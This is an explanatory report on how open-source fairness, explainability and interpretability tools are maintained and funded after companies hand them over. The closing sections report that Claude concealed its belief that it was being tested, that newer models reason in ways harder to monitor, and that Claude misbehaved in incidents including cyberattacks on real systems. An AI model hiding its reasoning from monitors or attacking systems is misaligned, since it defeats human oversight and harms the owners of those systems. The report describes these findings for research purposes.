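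### What moves and what stays behind

The licences already let anyone copy and change the code, so what a company gives up in a handover is control of the official version. That control has several parts, and a company can transfer some of them and keep the rest:

- the name and logo, by which users recognise the official version
- the repository, along with the right to accept changes
- publishing rights, meaning the accounts that can put a new release on PyPI
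- decision rules, such as who can become a maintainer and who settles a dispute

A tool's package name matters in a handover because people use it to install the tool. A copy of AI Fairness 360 is on PyPI as "aif360-fork2", and Ecosyste.ms counted 51 downloads of it in a month, against 21,647 for the original. Three accounts hold the publishing rights to the original. If their owners all left the project without passing on those rights, new maintainers could improve the code in the repository, but the usual install command would still install the old release.

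Paid staff normally stay with the company, which can give them other work immediately after the handover. They take much of their knowledge of the tool with them, such as why a test tolerates a certain error or which users rely on an odd function. New maintainers can learn what the code does by reading it, but they often can't tell why it was written that way.

A project also needs computers to test each proposed change. A team inside a company can use the company's machines, but an independent project has to find its own. Fairlearn thanks outside organisations for free processor time on their testing servers. Relying on such services can disrupt work. In April 2022 an update broke one of them, and contributors could preview changes to the project's website only on their own computers, according to notes of the project's weekly calls (Fairlearn, 2022).

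LF AI (2020), the Linux Foundation body that received IBM's toolkits, announced that they had moved "with all the legal formalities, new logos, websites and GitHub locations". But the home pages that Ecosyste.ms lists for AI Fairness 360 and AI Explainability 360 are still at IBM Research addresses. AI Fairness 360's guidance on choosing a measure of bias is there too. IBM no longer owns the project, but users could lose this guidance if IBM switched off a server.

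### What a foundation provides

Foundation hosting means that a nonprofit holds a project's name and oversees its rules. LF AI & Data (formerly LF AI) lists the services it provided for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as programme management, event coordination, legal services, and marketing, which ranged from building a website to promoting the project. The list doesn't include developers. A hosted project still has to find people to fix its bugs, either through an employer who pays them or among volunteers with a lot of free time.

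The foundation sorts its projects by maturity. New ones start in "incubation", and those that meet its criteria "graduate". According to the foundation, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox entered incubation in June 2020 and graduated in December 2021. The foundation cited the toolbox's adoption, steady contributions from several organisations, and documented rules for running the project. Graduation made the toolbox eligible for a voting seat on the foundation's technical council and for further services. However, graduation only assesses a project at one time and doesn't commit anyone to future work.

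Neutral ownership is supposed to make other companies more willing to contribute, because no competitor controls the tool. When the toolbox graduated, the co-chair of the foundation's committee on trusted AI named contributors and adopters from Intel, General Motors, Microsoft and several universities. Microsoft had also built its own security tool, Counterfit, partly on the toolbox. It is hard to tell how much of this the foundation brought about, because the toolbox's MIT licence had always allowed such use.

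IBM also kept a leading role in the work after it gave up ownership of the toolbox. Beat Buesser, the project's leader at graduation, worked at IBM Research, which describes development after the donation as led by its own team, for both internal and external users.

### IBM's three toolkits since 2020

All three toolkits are still available, but they differ greatly in how much work they have received:

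| | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | AI Fairness 360 | AI Explainability 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest release | 1.20.1 (July 2025) | 0.6.1 (April 2024) | 0.3.0 |
| Last recorded code change | November or December 2025 | 2024 or early 2025 | July 2024 |
| Commits over the project's life | 9,828 | 358 | 477 |
| Downloads in a recent month | 27,716 | 21,647 | about 1,650 |

The commit counts come from Ecosyste.ms. The download counts come from pepy.tech for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Ecosyste.ms for AI Fairness 360, and DepScope for AI Explainability 360. The DepScope figure is scaled up from a weekly count of 385. The download counts include automated installs and probably cover different months.

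AI Fairness 360 now has little activity. In the latest year that Ecosyste.ms covers, outsiders and maintainers opened a total of nine pull requests, and the project accepted one. Users opened four issues and received no replies. They can still open new issues, and 210 are open.

AI Explainability 360 was not archived when Ecosyste.ms checked it in October 2024, three months after its last recorded change. Its version number has not changed since. IBM's researchers had kept adding methods until then, including one from a 2024 paper, so they seem to have used the toolkit partly to release their own research.

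The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox was active when Owotogbe and colleagues took their count in January 2026, but its status is now doubtful. Beam (2026), a service that tracks open-source projects, dates the last commit to 13 November 2025, which would have made the toolbox inactive on 12 May 2026 under the 180-day rule. OpenTrain, which matches research papers with code, checked the repository on 9 June 2026 and found that the last upload was on 12 December 2025, 179 days earlier and just within the limit. The two dates may differ because an upload can go to a side branch without changing the main version.

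LFX Insights, the Linux Foundation's dashboard for open-source projects, labels the toolbox "active" and describes its releases as regular. It also gives the toolbox a health score of 43 out of 65, lists slow development as the reason for the low score, and reports a median maintainer response time of 30 days. The "active" label is undated and may be older than the slowdown.

The slowdown matters more for a security tool than for one that computes ratios. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10, in all versions up to 1.20.1. The toolbox's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs, loads model files unsafely, so an attacker's file could run code on the computer of the person testing it. Version 1.20.1 is the newest release that pepy.tech lists, so users have no repaired version to install. The flaw shouldn't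 affect people who use the toolbox without the Kubeflow component.

### Why one toolkit lasted longer

All three toolkits moved from the same company to the same foundation, so foundation hosting can't explain the difference between them. This makes them a useful comparison, though three projects are too few to settle the question.

Low user demand may explain why AI Explainability 360 stalled, but it doesn't explain why AI Fairness 360 did. AI Fairness 360 has about as many downloads as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and was downloaded about 36,000 times in March 2026. Downloads don't bring a project money or code, though. Many of AI Fairness 360's users are probably students working through tutorials, as most public users of fairness libraries are, and students have little reason to help maintain the software after their course ends.

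Funding is the best-supported explanation. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid IBM to "maintain and extend" the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, IBM manager Nathalie Baracaldo Angel told VentureBeat in *When is ART useful*. The money came through a programme on defending AI against deception, and DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists the toolbox among the programme's results. IBM later worked with another Defense Department programme on a "hardened" extension for military needs such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. The Defense Department wanted the toolbox and could pay for its development, and no similar backer is known for the other two toolkits.

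If the funding was the main cause, development of the toolbox should slow when the funding runs out. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that development of research software can decline once the project that funded it ends. Development of the toolbox has slowed since mid-2025, but VentureBeat gives neither the amount of DARPA's funding nor its end date, so the slowdown can't be matched to a loss of funding.

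The toolkits also differ in subject. Unlike a set of fairness measures, which can be finished, a library of attacks always needs additions. Angel described adding attacks and defences for audio, object tracking and models that combine images with text.

A broad scope can also make a toolkit hard to maintain. AI Explainability 360 has 18 parts that users can install separately. Three need Python 3.6 and the other 15 need Python 3.10, so a user can't install parts from both groups in the same environment. AI Fairness 360 supports Python 3.8 to 3.11. One of its optional parts uses Fairlearn, whose current version needs Python 3.11 or later, so only 3.11 works with the current versions of both. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is at least as broad, with support for more than eight machine-learning libraries, but IBM had outside money to maintain it.

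### Bus factor

A project's *bus factor*, or truck factor, is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall it. A handover is meant to raise this number, because a project with maintainers at five organisations should survive if one organisation stops contributing. Researchers estimate the bus factor from the record of who changed the code, since it can't be observed directly until people leave.

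Ecosyste.ms publishes a simple measure of concentration, the "development distribution score":

score = 1 − (commits by the most active author ÷ all commits)

In 2024 Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI / AIF360* listed 339 commits by 71 authors and a score of 0.628 for how widely the commits were spread among them. The score is 1 minus the most active author's share, so 0 means that one person made every commit and a score near 1 means that nobody made a large share. AIF360's most active author made 37.2% of the commits, or about 126.

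A later count by Ecosyste.ms lists how many commits each leading author made, so anyone can check the formula. The top entry has 140 of 358 commits, or 39.1%, which gives the published score of 0.609. But the same developer is listed again under another email address, with 20 more commits. Combining the two entries raises the developer's share to 44.7% and lowers the score to 0.553. The developer with the next-largest total has 26 commits across two addresses. These two people made 186 of the 358 commits, just over half, in a project with 72 listed authors.

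The scores for IBM's three toolkits are close together:

| Toolkit | Listed authors | Score | Commits by the top entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 131 | 0.693 | about 3,022 |
| AI Explainability 360 | 40 | 0.646 | about 169 |
| AI Fairness 360 | 72 | 0.609 | 140 |

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has the highest score, but its lead is too small to have predicted that it would outlast the others. The score covers a project's whole history, so it can stay the same for years after everyone has left. It also ignores how the commits are divided among everyone but the top author. If one person made 40 of a project's 100 commits, the score is 0.6 whether two colleagues made 30 each or 60 strangers made one each, but losing the top author would do much less damage to the first project.

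A score based only on the past year can also mislead. AI Fairness 360 scored 0.5 with two commits by two people in one year, while a project whose only maintainer made 500 commits would score 0. A commit can be a corrected spelling or a new algorithm, so even a perfect count of commits would measure knowledge imperfectly.

Another approach is to count the people who can accept changes. For the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, LFX Insights lists three active maintainers who can do so, and contributors from 126 organisations. If those three left, the other contributors could still propose repairs, but someone who controls the repository would have to appoint new maintainers before any repairs reached users. A foundation can help because it still exists after the original team has gone.

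Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated a project's truck factor by first working out who knew each file well, based on who created it and who had changed it since. They then removed developers from the analysis one at a time, starting with whoever knew the most files, until more than half of the files had nobody left who knew them well. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. Of 133 popular GitHub projects, 65% had a truck factor of one or two.

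Open-source projects often die when their main developers leave, but sometimes others take over. *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects and found 315 that had lost all the developers in their "truck factor", the small group a project depends on to keep going. New core developers took over 128 of these (41%). Most of the newcomers who answered a survey had stepped in because they used the software themselves. The main obstacles they named were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the repository. A company can quickly remove the second obstacle by granting that permission before its staff leave. These were popular projects, however, and new maintainers would probably be harder to find for a small fairness toolkit.

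### Fairlearn

Fairlearn began in 2018 as one Microsoft researcher's package and grew in the second half of 2019, when contributors from Azure's machine-learning team and Microsoft Research joined. In 2021 it adopted written rules under which no single company controls the project. It now lists nine maintainers, including the founder, Miro Dudík, and Hilde Weerts, who recruited students and colleagues in Eindhoven.

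The project has published fewer releases since the change. These are its numbered releases per year, without test versions, from piwheels:

| Year | Releases |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 |
| 2021 | 4 |
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 |
| 2024 | 2 |
| 2025 | 1 |
| 2026 (to June) | 1 |

The figure for 2020 is somewhat inflated, because four of the seven releases were small updates in January and February. But the project also went almost 16 months without a release, from July 2021 to October 2022, its longest gap since regular releases began.

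The notes from the weekly calls give a rare view of a project just after a handover. In February 2022 the team planned to publish version 0.8 by 31 March, before a conference for Python programmers. The release came out on 28 October, seven months late. The project had people to write code but too few to check it. The notes record "bottlenecks from not having enough technical ML / stats reviewers", and one contribution of more than 2,000 lines was waiting for review.

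Student contributors added to this problem. Two were due to finish in February 2022, but in April the maintainers were still chasing them about unfinished pull requests. When a student leaves before anyone has reviewed their code, a maintainer who didn't write it has to finish the work. Still, students can write useful algorithms, and universities gain from giving them real projects.

Money was scarce enough that in February 2022 the group considered applying to a Google scheme that pays $5,000 to $15,000 for a technical writer. The notes record doubts about accepting sponsorship from Google, and the group decided to consult the other maintainers and its advisory board. A project that has just left one company's control has reason to be careful about its next sponsor, so neutral governance can make money harder to accept. The group also discussed again whether to join NumFOCUS, a nonprofit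 that supports scientific software.

It isn't clear who pays Fairlearn's maintainers today. The project says "several companies and academic institutions" help to keep it going. That could mean salaried time, grants or free testing servers, and the statement doesn't show how many of the nine maintainers work on Fairlearn as part of a paid job. If one employer paid for most of the hours, the project would be more fragile than its list of maintainers suggests.

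The Fairlearn team saved itself some work by borrowing from scikit-learn, which many Fairlearn users already know. It made compatibility with scikit-learn a priority in 2021. That December, when the maintainers had to decide how to treat experimental methods, they considered following scikit-learn's practice of including established methods and documenting their limits. Newcomers who have worked on scikit-learn also have less to learn before contributing to Fairlearn, because the two projects share conventions.

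Fairlearn's maintainers seem to have eased the shortage of reviewers since then. Ecosyste.ms counted 105 pull requests from 18 authors in one recent year, and bots opened only two of those requests. The project accepted 86 and took 12 days on average to close a pull request. For the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI / adversarial-robustness-toolbox issue stats* counted 135 pull requests in a year, but bots opened 101 of them. People opened the other 34, about a third of Fairlearn's 103. The two counts may cover different years.

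Neutral governance may have helped Fairlearn survive, since it let people outside Microsoft take on real authority. But Microsoft also had a commercial reason to keep the package working, because its Responsible AI Toolbox includes Fairlearn. Before the handover, the founders had also rebuilt the package around what practitioners needed. A single project can't show which of these factors mattered most.

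### The Model Card Toolkit

Google decided to hand over the Model Card Toolkit before it had anyone to take it. On 16 August 2022, Robert Crowe of Google announced on a mailing list that the toolkit would move to TFX Addons, a group that wrote extensions for Google's machine-learning platform. In the announcement, *Model Cards coming to TFX-Addons!* (Crowe, 2022), he asked for volunteers to "assume ownership of the code", and four people offered within a day.

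A contributor with the username codesue later announced the change to users in *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*, which received no replies. According to codesue, the toolkit was now "a community-led open source project" that depended on outsiders for bug fixes and documentation. The new team planned to improve the contributor guide, automate tests and cut the number of required packages.

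The volunteers took on the work without gaining full control. The toolkit stayed under the TensorFlow organisation on GitHub. When its guides had to leave TensorFlow's website, the team couldn't use GitHub's free web hosting because the organisation hadn't enabled it. In *Move documentation from tensorflow.org*, codesue listed the steps for building a new site, starting with choosing a host. The task was marked as open to contributions, but no one had taken it on when the owner archived the repository.

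The group's rules divided work and authority in a similar way. SIG TFX-Addons' *TFX Addons* states that Google would not maintain the community's projects or answer their users' questions, but could reject any proposal. If a project lost its leaders and the group found no new ones, the group would archive it. Google's platform team offered to help run the group and its infrastructure. These rules applied mainly to code in the group's shared repository, so they may not have governed every decision about the toolkit.

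Some of the planned work got done. In the toolkit's final state, TensorFlow is an optional extra, so teams that use another framework can install the toolkit without it. But the last code change that Ecosyste.ms records is from 26 July 2023, just over 11 months after Crowe's call for volunteers. The repository was archived on 27 September 2024, according to GitHub's notice. In the 14 months between, a new user would have found a toolkit that looked open to contributions but had nobody working on it.

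It isn't known why the volunteers stopped. The toolkit had only 427 stars, so it may have had too few users to supply replacements. Members of the wider group worked at companies such as Spotify, Twitter and OpenX, and people with such jobs can contribute only as long as their employers allow it or they have free time. The toolkit was also tied to a platform for which Google was publishing fewer and fewer releases.

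The toolkit's new team had much less time to form than Fairlearn's. Fairlearn's contributors had worked together for more than a year before the project changed its rules, and its founder stayed on as a maintainer. Google recruited the toolkit's volunteers from a mailing list after deciding to leave. Google's engineers may have helped the volunteers for a while, since Crowe asked them to start planning the move together, but the volunteers still had to learn the code while taking responsibility for it.

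The move also left one part of the toolkit in another repository, TFX Addons. From version 2.0.0, users had to install that component separately to generate model cards automatically inside Google's platform. TFX Addons was last changed in June 2024, and by April 2026 PT-Edge, an index of machine-learning software, listed it as archived too.

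## Upkeep of interpretability libraries for language models

Researchers use interpretability libraries to study what happens inside a language model between the question and the answer. These libraries need the model itself, whereas a fairness toolkit such as Fairlearn can work from a table of predictions. Maintainers of interpretability libraries therefore have to keep up with changes in how developers build models. There is an unusually full public record of this work for one library, TransformerLens, including how its maintainers tried to pay for it.

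### What the libraries do

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In most current models, each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second component, usually called the MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*.

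TransformerLens lets users load an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and save any of its activations. Users can also attach *hooks*, functions that edit, remove or replace activations while the model runs. Researchers use the library for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithms a model learned in training.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which part of a model supplies the city that a landmark is in. She runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves its activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", but replaces one activation, say the residual stream after layer 5 at the landmark's name, with the one she saved. If the model now leans towards Paris, that activation carried information about the city. She can measure the effect with d, the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome":

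share of the effect = (d with the replacement − d for the Colosseum) ÷ (d for the Eiffel Tower − d for the Colosseum)

If d is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum and 2 with the replacement, the share is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, so replacing one activation moved d three quarters of the way from −4 to 4. Repeating the test at every layer and position shows where the information travels, though other places may carry the same information even when one has a large share.

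### Why each new model creates work

A hook has to attach to a particular component, and components are in different places in different models. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the attention component of GPT-2's first layer is called transformer.h.0.attn, while Llama's is called model.layers.0.self_attn. A translation table can handle differences in names, but differences in structure are harder to handle.

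Attention components consist of several "heads" that work in parallel, and a lot of analysis code assumes that every layer has the same number of them. But different layers of Poolside's Laguna models can have different numbers of query heads, according to Hugging Face's April 2026 release notes, and Mamba models have no attention heads. A researcher who stores results in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head, would have to rewrite that code for Laguna.

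Until version 3.0, TransformerLens handled this variety by rebuilding every model. Contributors mapped each architecture, the general plan a family of models shares, onto a single transformer written in the library's own code. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls this "a beautiful design in theory", because analysis code written once worked on every supported model. But adding an architecture took a lot of work, and any difference between the copy and the original could introduce a bug.

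Such a bug may not cause a crash. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists a fix in version 2.8.1 that set the correct "rotary base" for Llama 3.1, a constant the model uses to encode word positions. With the wrong constant, the library's copy of the model would still produce text, but its activations would differ from those of the real Llama. A researcher's findings about the copy might therefore not apply to the real model.

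### From Nanda to Meyer

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He had tried to do independent research and become "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Researchers had good software for running and training models but very little for examining their internals. The interface of Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool for this work, heavily inspired the new library.

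Nanda later moved on to other work. At the end of March 2024, Joseph Bloom, who is credited with Nanda in the library's citation, asked Bryce Meyer to take over as primary maintainer. Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience and no research background, started part-time in April. By the 2.0 announcement about a month later, he and the contributors had dealt with every open pull request, many of which had waited a long time, and merged about 30 from around 20 people. The library evidently had plenty of people willing to write code but nobody with the time to review it. Fairlearn had the same problem after it left Microsoft's control.

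Users told Meyer that missing models were one of their most common problems. Meyer, in *TransformerLens 2.0*, expected the problem to grow with the number of available models, and listed three ideas for solving it:

- a general wrapper that could take in a model from Hugging Face
- plug-ins, so that outsiders could publish support for a model separately
- shared configuration, so that models could reuse more of each other's code

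He thought it "very likely that none of these current ideas" would be the answer, but version 3.0 used a form of the first one.

Meyer also wanted to verify that the rebuilt models were correct. The obvious test is to give the original and the copy the same text and compare their logits. At the time this was too much to ask of contributors, so he planned a tool to automate it, and version 2.8.1 included one. Large models were harder to test routinely, since even the smallest Llama model had seven billion parameters. The best guess at a solution was to test a small, untrained model with the same structure, which would be less accurate than testing the real one but would take much less compute.

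### The 2025 appeal

In 2025 Meyer asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. He had a proof of concept for the wrapper, called TransformerBridge, and wanted $10,000 to spend two months bringing it to beta. Another $3,000 would go to Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal was $30,000, which he said would let him manage the library for the rest of 2025.

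Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and paid for the two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his own projects would benefit from the new version, though not financially. Austin Chen added what he called a small donation. Meyer later reported that a beta was out and covered 90% of use cases, and that full-time development "has been funded through the end of the year", which gave him the time he had asked for. He didn't give the total or name all the sources, so some of the money may have come from outside the appeal.

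At $10,000 for two months, a year of Meyer's work would cost $60,000, which is probably well below what an engineer with his experience could earn at a technology company. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, who supported the appeal, wrote that more than 500 public repositories relied on the library, including some from Meta's researchers and from the safety organisations Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. Split among 500 repositories, $60,000 is $120 each. Those repositories doubtless include student work, as they did for the fairness toolkits, since ARENA, a training course in AI safety, teaches with TransformerLens. Still, some of the organisations using the library could easily have paid $120, and in practice its future depended on whether a few individuals noticed an appeal.

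Nanda gave as a reason for donating that open tools speed up the work of "people outside big orgs". This also explains why companies might not donate, since a lab with its own equivalent of Garcon has less need of a public library. Independent researchers and students need one most but have the least money.

### From Meyer to Larson

Jonah Larson became primary maintainer in February 2026 because Meyer needed to step back, but Larson doesn't say why. The change came soon after the period Meyer had described as funded, though the timing alone doesn't show that money was the reason.

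The handover went better than some earlier handovers of responsible-AI tools. Larson had worked with Meyer on other projects, had followed the new design since the summer of 2025 and had contributed code since that autumn. Meyer remained available for questions while Larson finished the release, which came out on 17 April 2026, about two months after the handover. The volunteers who took over Google's Model Card Toolkit had no comparable preparation.

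The project's description still lists both men as maintainers, but it has one primary maintainer, and losing that person may well be enough to stall the project. It is also unclear who pays Larson. His release announcement sets out a year of planned work but no source of funding for it.

### Architecture adapters

Version 3.0 loads Hugging Face's own version of the model instead of rebuilding it, as earlier versions did, and wraps it in a layer of code that Larson calls a bridge. For each architecture, a contributor writes an *adapter*, which lists where that architecture keeps its embedding (the step that turns tokens into numbers), attention, MLP, normalisation steps and layers. The bridge then places hooks on these parts, using the same names for every architecture. A researcher can therefore ask for the input to the first layer as `blocks.0.hook_in`, whichever model she has loaded.

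This reduces the work of adding a model in two ways. Someone still has to describe the parts of a new architecture but no longer has to reproduce its calculations, which should eliminate the errors made in reproducing them. Once an architecture has an adapter, other models that use it should need little or no work. Larson reports 48 architectures and 9,000 models at launch, or about 190 models per adapter. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, and Meyer put the number of individual models in the old design at 200.

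The figure of "9,000+ models" therefore mainly counts models that share a supported design, such as different sizes of Llama and the many versions that other people have retrained. It doesn't mean that anyone has tested 9,000 models. During the beta, Meyer described the figure of almost 5,000 as "hypothetical support". The project separately lists the models it has verified from end to end, and that list is more useful than the total to a researcher choosing a model.

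The main test suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face original, but it is written for transformers and doesn't cover the Mamba family. The developers wrote 81 separate tests for Mamba and still label its support experimental. They say they will revisit the main suite if similar architectures become a priority or a user asks.

The new design also has some drawbacks for users. By default, the old version simplified a model's parameters on loading, for example by merging some of the scaling in the normalisation steps into the calculations that followed. This changed the model's internal values but not its predictions. The bridge keeps the original parameters, so someone who repeats a 2023 experiment with the new defaults can get different activations even when the predictions are the same. A compatibility setting restores the old behaviour, but researchers need to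 know to turn it on.

At launch the bridge also lacked the old option for spreading a model across several processors, which large models usually need. Larson planned to work out a replacement within three months.

The adapters tie TransformerLens more closely to Hugging Face's code. If Hugging Face reorganises a model, the adapter may point to a component that has moved. Hugging Face has also sped up its releases. According to its *transformers 5.0.0*, minor releases would come every week instead of every five weeks. The first version 5 release included 1,200 changes since the previous minor release. Most updates won't touch any given model, and the test suite should catch a broken adapter, but somebody has to run the suite and fix the problems it finds. The new design replaces a large job for each architecture with a smaller one plus some continuing maintenance. That looks like a good exchange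 as long as the library has a maintainer, but a riskier one if he leaves.

Larson is building a tool that would use Anthropic's model Claude to draft an adapter from an architecture's name, and he may eventually automate the whole process. These drafts are easier to check than most code, because the wrapped model should produce the same outputs as the original. But that test would miss some mistakes. For example, an adapter could preserve the outputs but label the wrong component as "attention", which would mislead anyone who relied on the label.

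Version 3.0 keeps the old names and loading method working so that existing notebooks still run. Larson says this compatibility layer has "a real maintenance cost" and may remove it in version 4.0. Users who haven't updated their code by then will probably have to pin an old version.

### Other ways to pay for the work

TransformerLens has relied on donations to support one engineer at a time. Other interpretability tools have charitable grants, public money, company staff or a service of their own behind them:

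| Tool | What it provides | Who supports it | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Access to activations | Individual donors | Version 3.0, April 2026 |
| Neuronpedia | Website, data and its own engine | Charitable funds and donors | New demo, October 2026 |
| SAELens | Training and use of sparse autoencoders | Donors, jointly with Neuronpedia | In Neuronpedia's news, January 2026 |
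| nnsight | Experiments on remotely hosted models | US public research funding | In Neuronpedia's news, January 2026 |
| Gemma Scope | Trained sparse autoencoders for Google's open models | Google DeepMind | Second version, by January 2026 |
| Learning Interpretability Tool | Visual exploration of a model's behaviour | Google | Code update, May 2026 |

The evidence in the last column varies in strength. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, featured nnsight, SAELens and Gemma Scope 2 in one January 2026 update. A mention in another project's news shows that people were working with a tool at the time, but it is weak evidence of how quickly anyone fixes the tool's bugs.

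Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the individual neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. In 2024 its team announced that a one-year grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, was supporting the project and that Johnny Lin was working on it full-time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and AISTOF also funded it.

Lin made Neuronpedia's code public in March 2025, partly because his team had become a bottleneck, since its engineers had to build each new feature that a research group wanted. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the team put most major changes on hold for two months to clean up and document the code. The team also released more than four terabytes of data covering 11 models. Lin still expected his team to do most of the work on collaborations in the near term.

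The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported Neuronpedia's early work, no longer exists. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs applicants to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and focuses on AI safety and governance. EA Funds plans to provide funding that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", because it expects much more philanthropic money to arrive and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it. Such grants suit starting a new library better than maintaining an old one, though a maintainer could still apply.

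People outside the funds can't easily add up what charities have spent on such tools. Zhang notes in *May 2023 to March 2024*, a report on the old fund's grants, that 13 recipients of a total of $529,819 had asked for their grants not to be reported publicly.

Neuronpedia and SAELens now also take donations together through Ashgro, a nonprofit that hosts them, according to Neuronpedia's *Decode*. SAELens is a library for *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of features, each of which ideally matches one concept. One of the easiest ways to reduce upkeep is to drop a feature that another project maintains. Meyer did this in version 2.0 of TransformerLens, removing its short-lived code for using sparse autoencoders and sending users to SAELens.

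#### A tool that its makers need

In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, its own software for reading and changing activations. The team had built it to run the website, so they have a reason to maintain it even without outside users. Lin (2026) says in *Introducing* that the team expects to keep supporting new models "as we rely on it" for Neuronpedia and future platforms. Google had a similar reason to maintain the package behind Fairness Indicators. But Neuronpedia depends on grants and donations, so a loss of funding could end both the website and the software.

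The engine is built on vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on one large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration on the same model, the engine finished about seven times sooner. It has 34 standard places to attach hooks. The team has checked more than 50 models against other engines and the Hugging Face originals. This is far fewer than 9,000, but the count includes only models that have been tested.

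The checks also found wrong outputs in other engines, and the team helped fix these errors. Two libraries with overlapping functions may compete for the same few contributors and donors, but the errors might have gone unnoticed for longer if there had been only one library.

#### Public money and shared computers

Hardware to run large models is another expense. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter, far more than one ordinary graphics card can hold. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company studied Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model of this size, in one overnight run. Its engineers forked an existing program for running models and added code to save activations. They changed as little of the original as they could, which makes it easier to carry their changes over when the original is updated.

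Most university groups have neither the computers nor the engineers to run large models. The US National Science Foundation has funded the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that runs large open models on shared computers. Researchers write experiments in nnsight, its accompanying library, and the service runs them and returns the activations. A public grant can pay for hardware as well as programmers, which a $10,000 donation cannot. The hosted models become unavailable if funding for the computers ends, but the library would still work on models small enough to run on a researcher's own machine.

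#### Tools and code from companies

Company-backed tools have paid maintainers for as long as the company chooses to fund them. Meta's Captum, a library for PyTorch models, mainly identifies which parts of an input led to a prediction. Many of its methods need only the input, the output and the gradients (how much the output shifts when the input changes slightly), so they don't require a detailed map of every component. Such tools take less work to maintain than TransformerLens, but they reveal less about the model's intermediate steps.

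Gemma Scope consists mostly of trained networks called sparse autoencoders, with very little code. The autoencoders need hardly any upkeep, but each works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. Researchers therefore need a new set for every new generation of Gemma. Training a set takes far more computing power than most of them have, so they rely on Google DeepMind to keep producing new ones.

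Labs also publish code with research papers, usually without offering to maintain it. OpenAI did this with a method that uses one language model to describe what the neurons of another respond to. As with Lucid, the method survived because someone outside the company needed it. Lin kept a modified version of the code going, and Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* lists changes that let it work with newer models, as well as further improvements to the descriptions in May 2025.

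### Closed models

All of these libraries need the model's parameters. Customers of Claude or ChatGPT send text to a company's computers and get text back, so they can't save activations or attach hooks. Better maintenance of the libraries wouldn't give them this access, just as better fairness toolkits wouldn't have given outside auditors the data they lacked.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with *natural language autoencoders*, a method that translates activations into sentences. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method revealed cases in which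 Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

Anthropic released the training code and trained versions for popular open models. Outsiders can therefore check whether the method works in general, but they can't repeat the finding about Claude. The researchers supported their case studies with other methods, but they had to run those inside Anthropic too.

The same division appears on Neuronpedia's website. Visitors can browse diagrams that Anthropic published of the steps inside Claude Haiku 3.5, next to diagrams of Google's small open model Gemma-2-2b, as Neuronpedia explained when it added them. Visitors with a new question can generate a new diagram for Gemma, but for Claude they can see only the examples that Anthropic chose to publish.

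Public libraries could still be useful inside companies. According to the 2025 appeal for TransformerLens, the bridge would load any PyTorch model, including private ones in "closed environments". If a lab adopted a public library for its own models, its engineers would have a reason to contribute fixes, and findings from inside and outside the lab would be easier to compare. A lab might also run outsiders' experiments on its own computers and return only the results, as the National Deep Inference Fabric does with open models. The lab would have to decide which results were safe to release, because enough activations could reveal a lot about the model.

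### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main aim had been to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how the components interact.

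One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming less reliable for catching problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. The team also spends more time investigating incidents in which Claude misbehaved, such as cyberattacks on real systems, where it matters a lot what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

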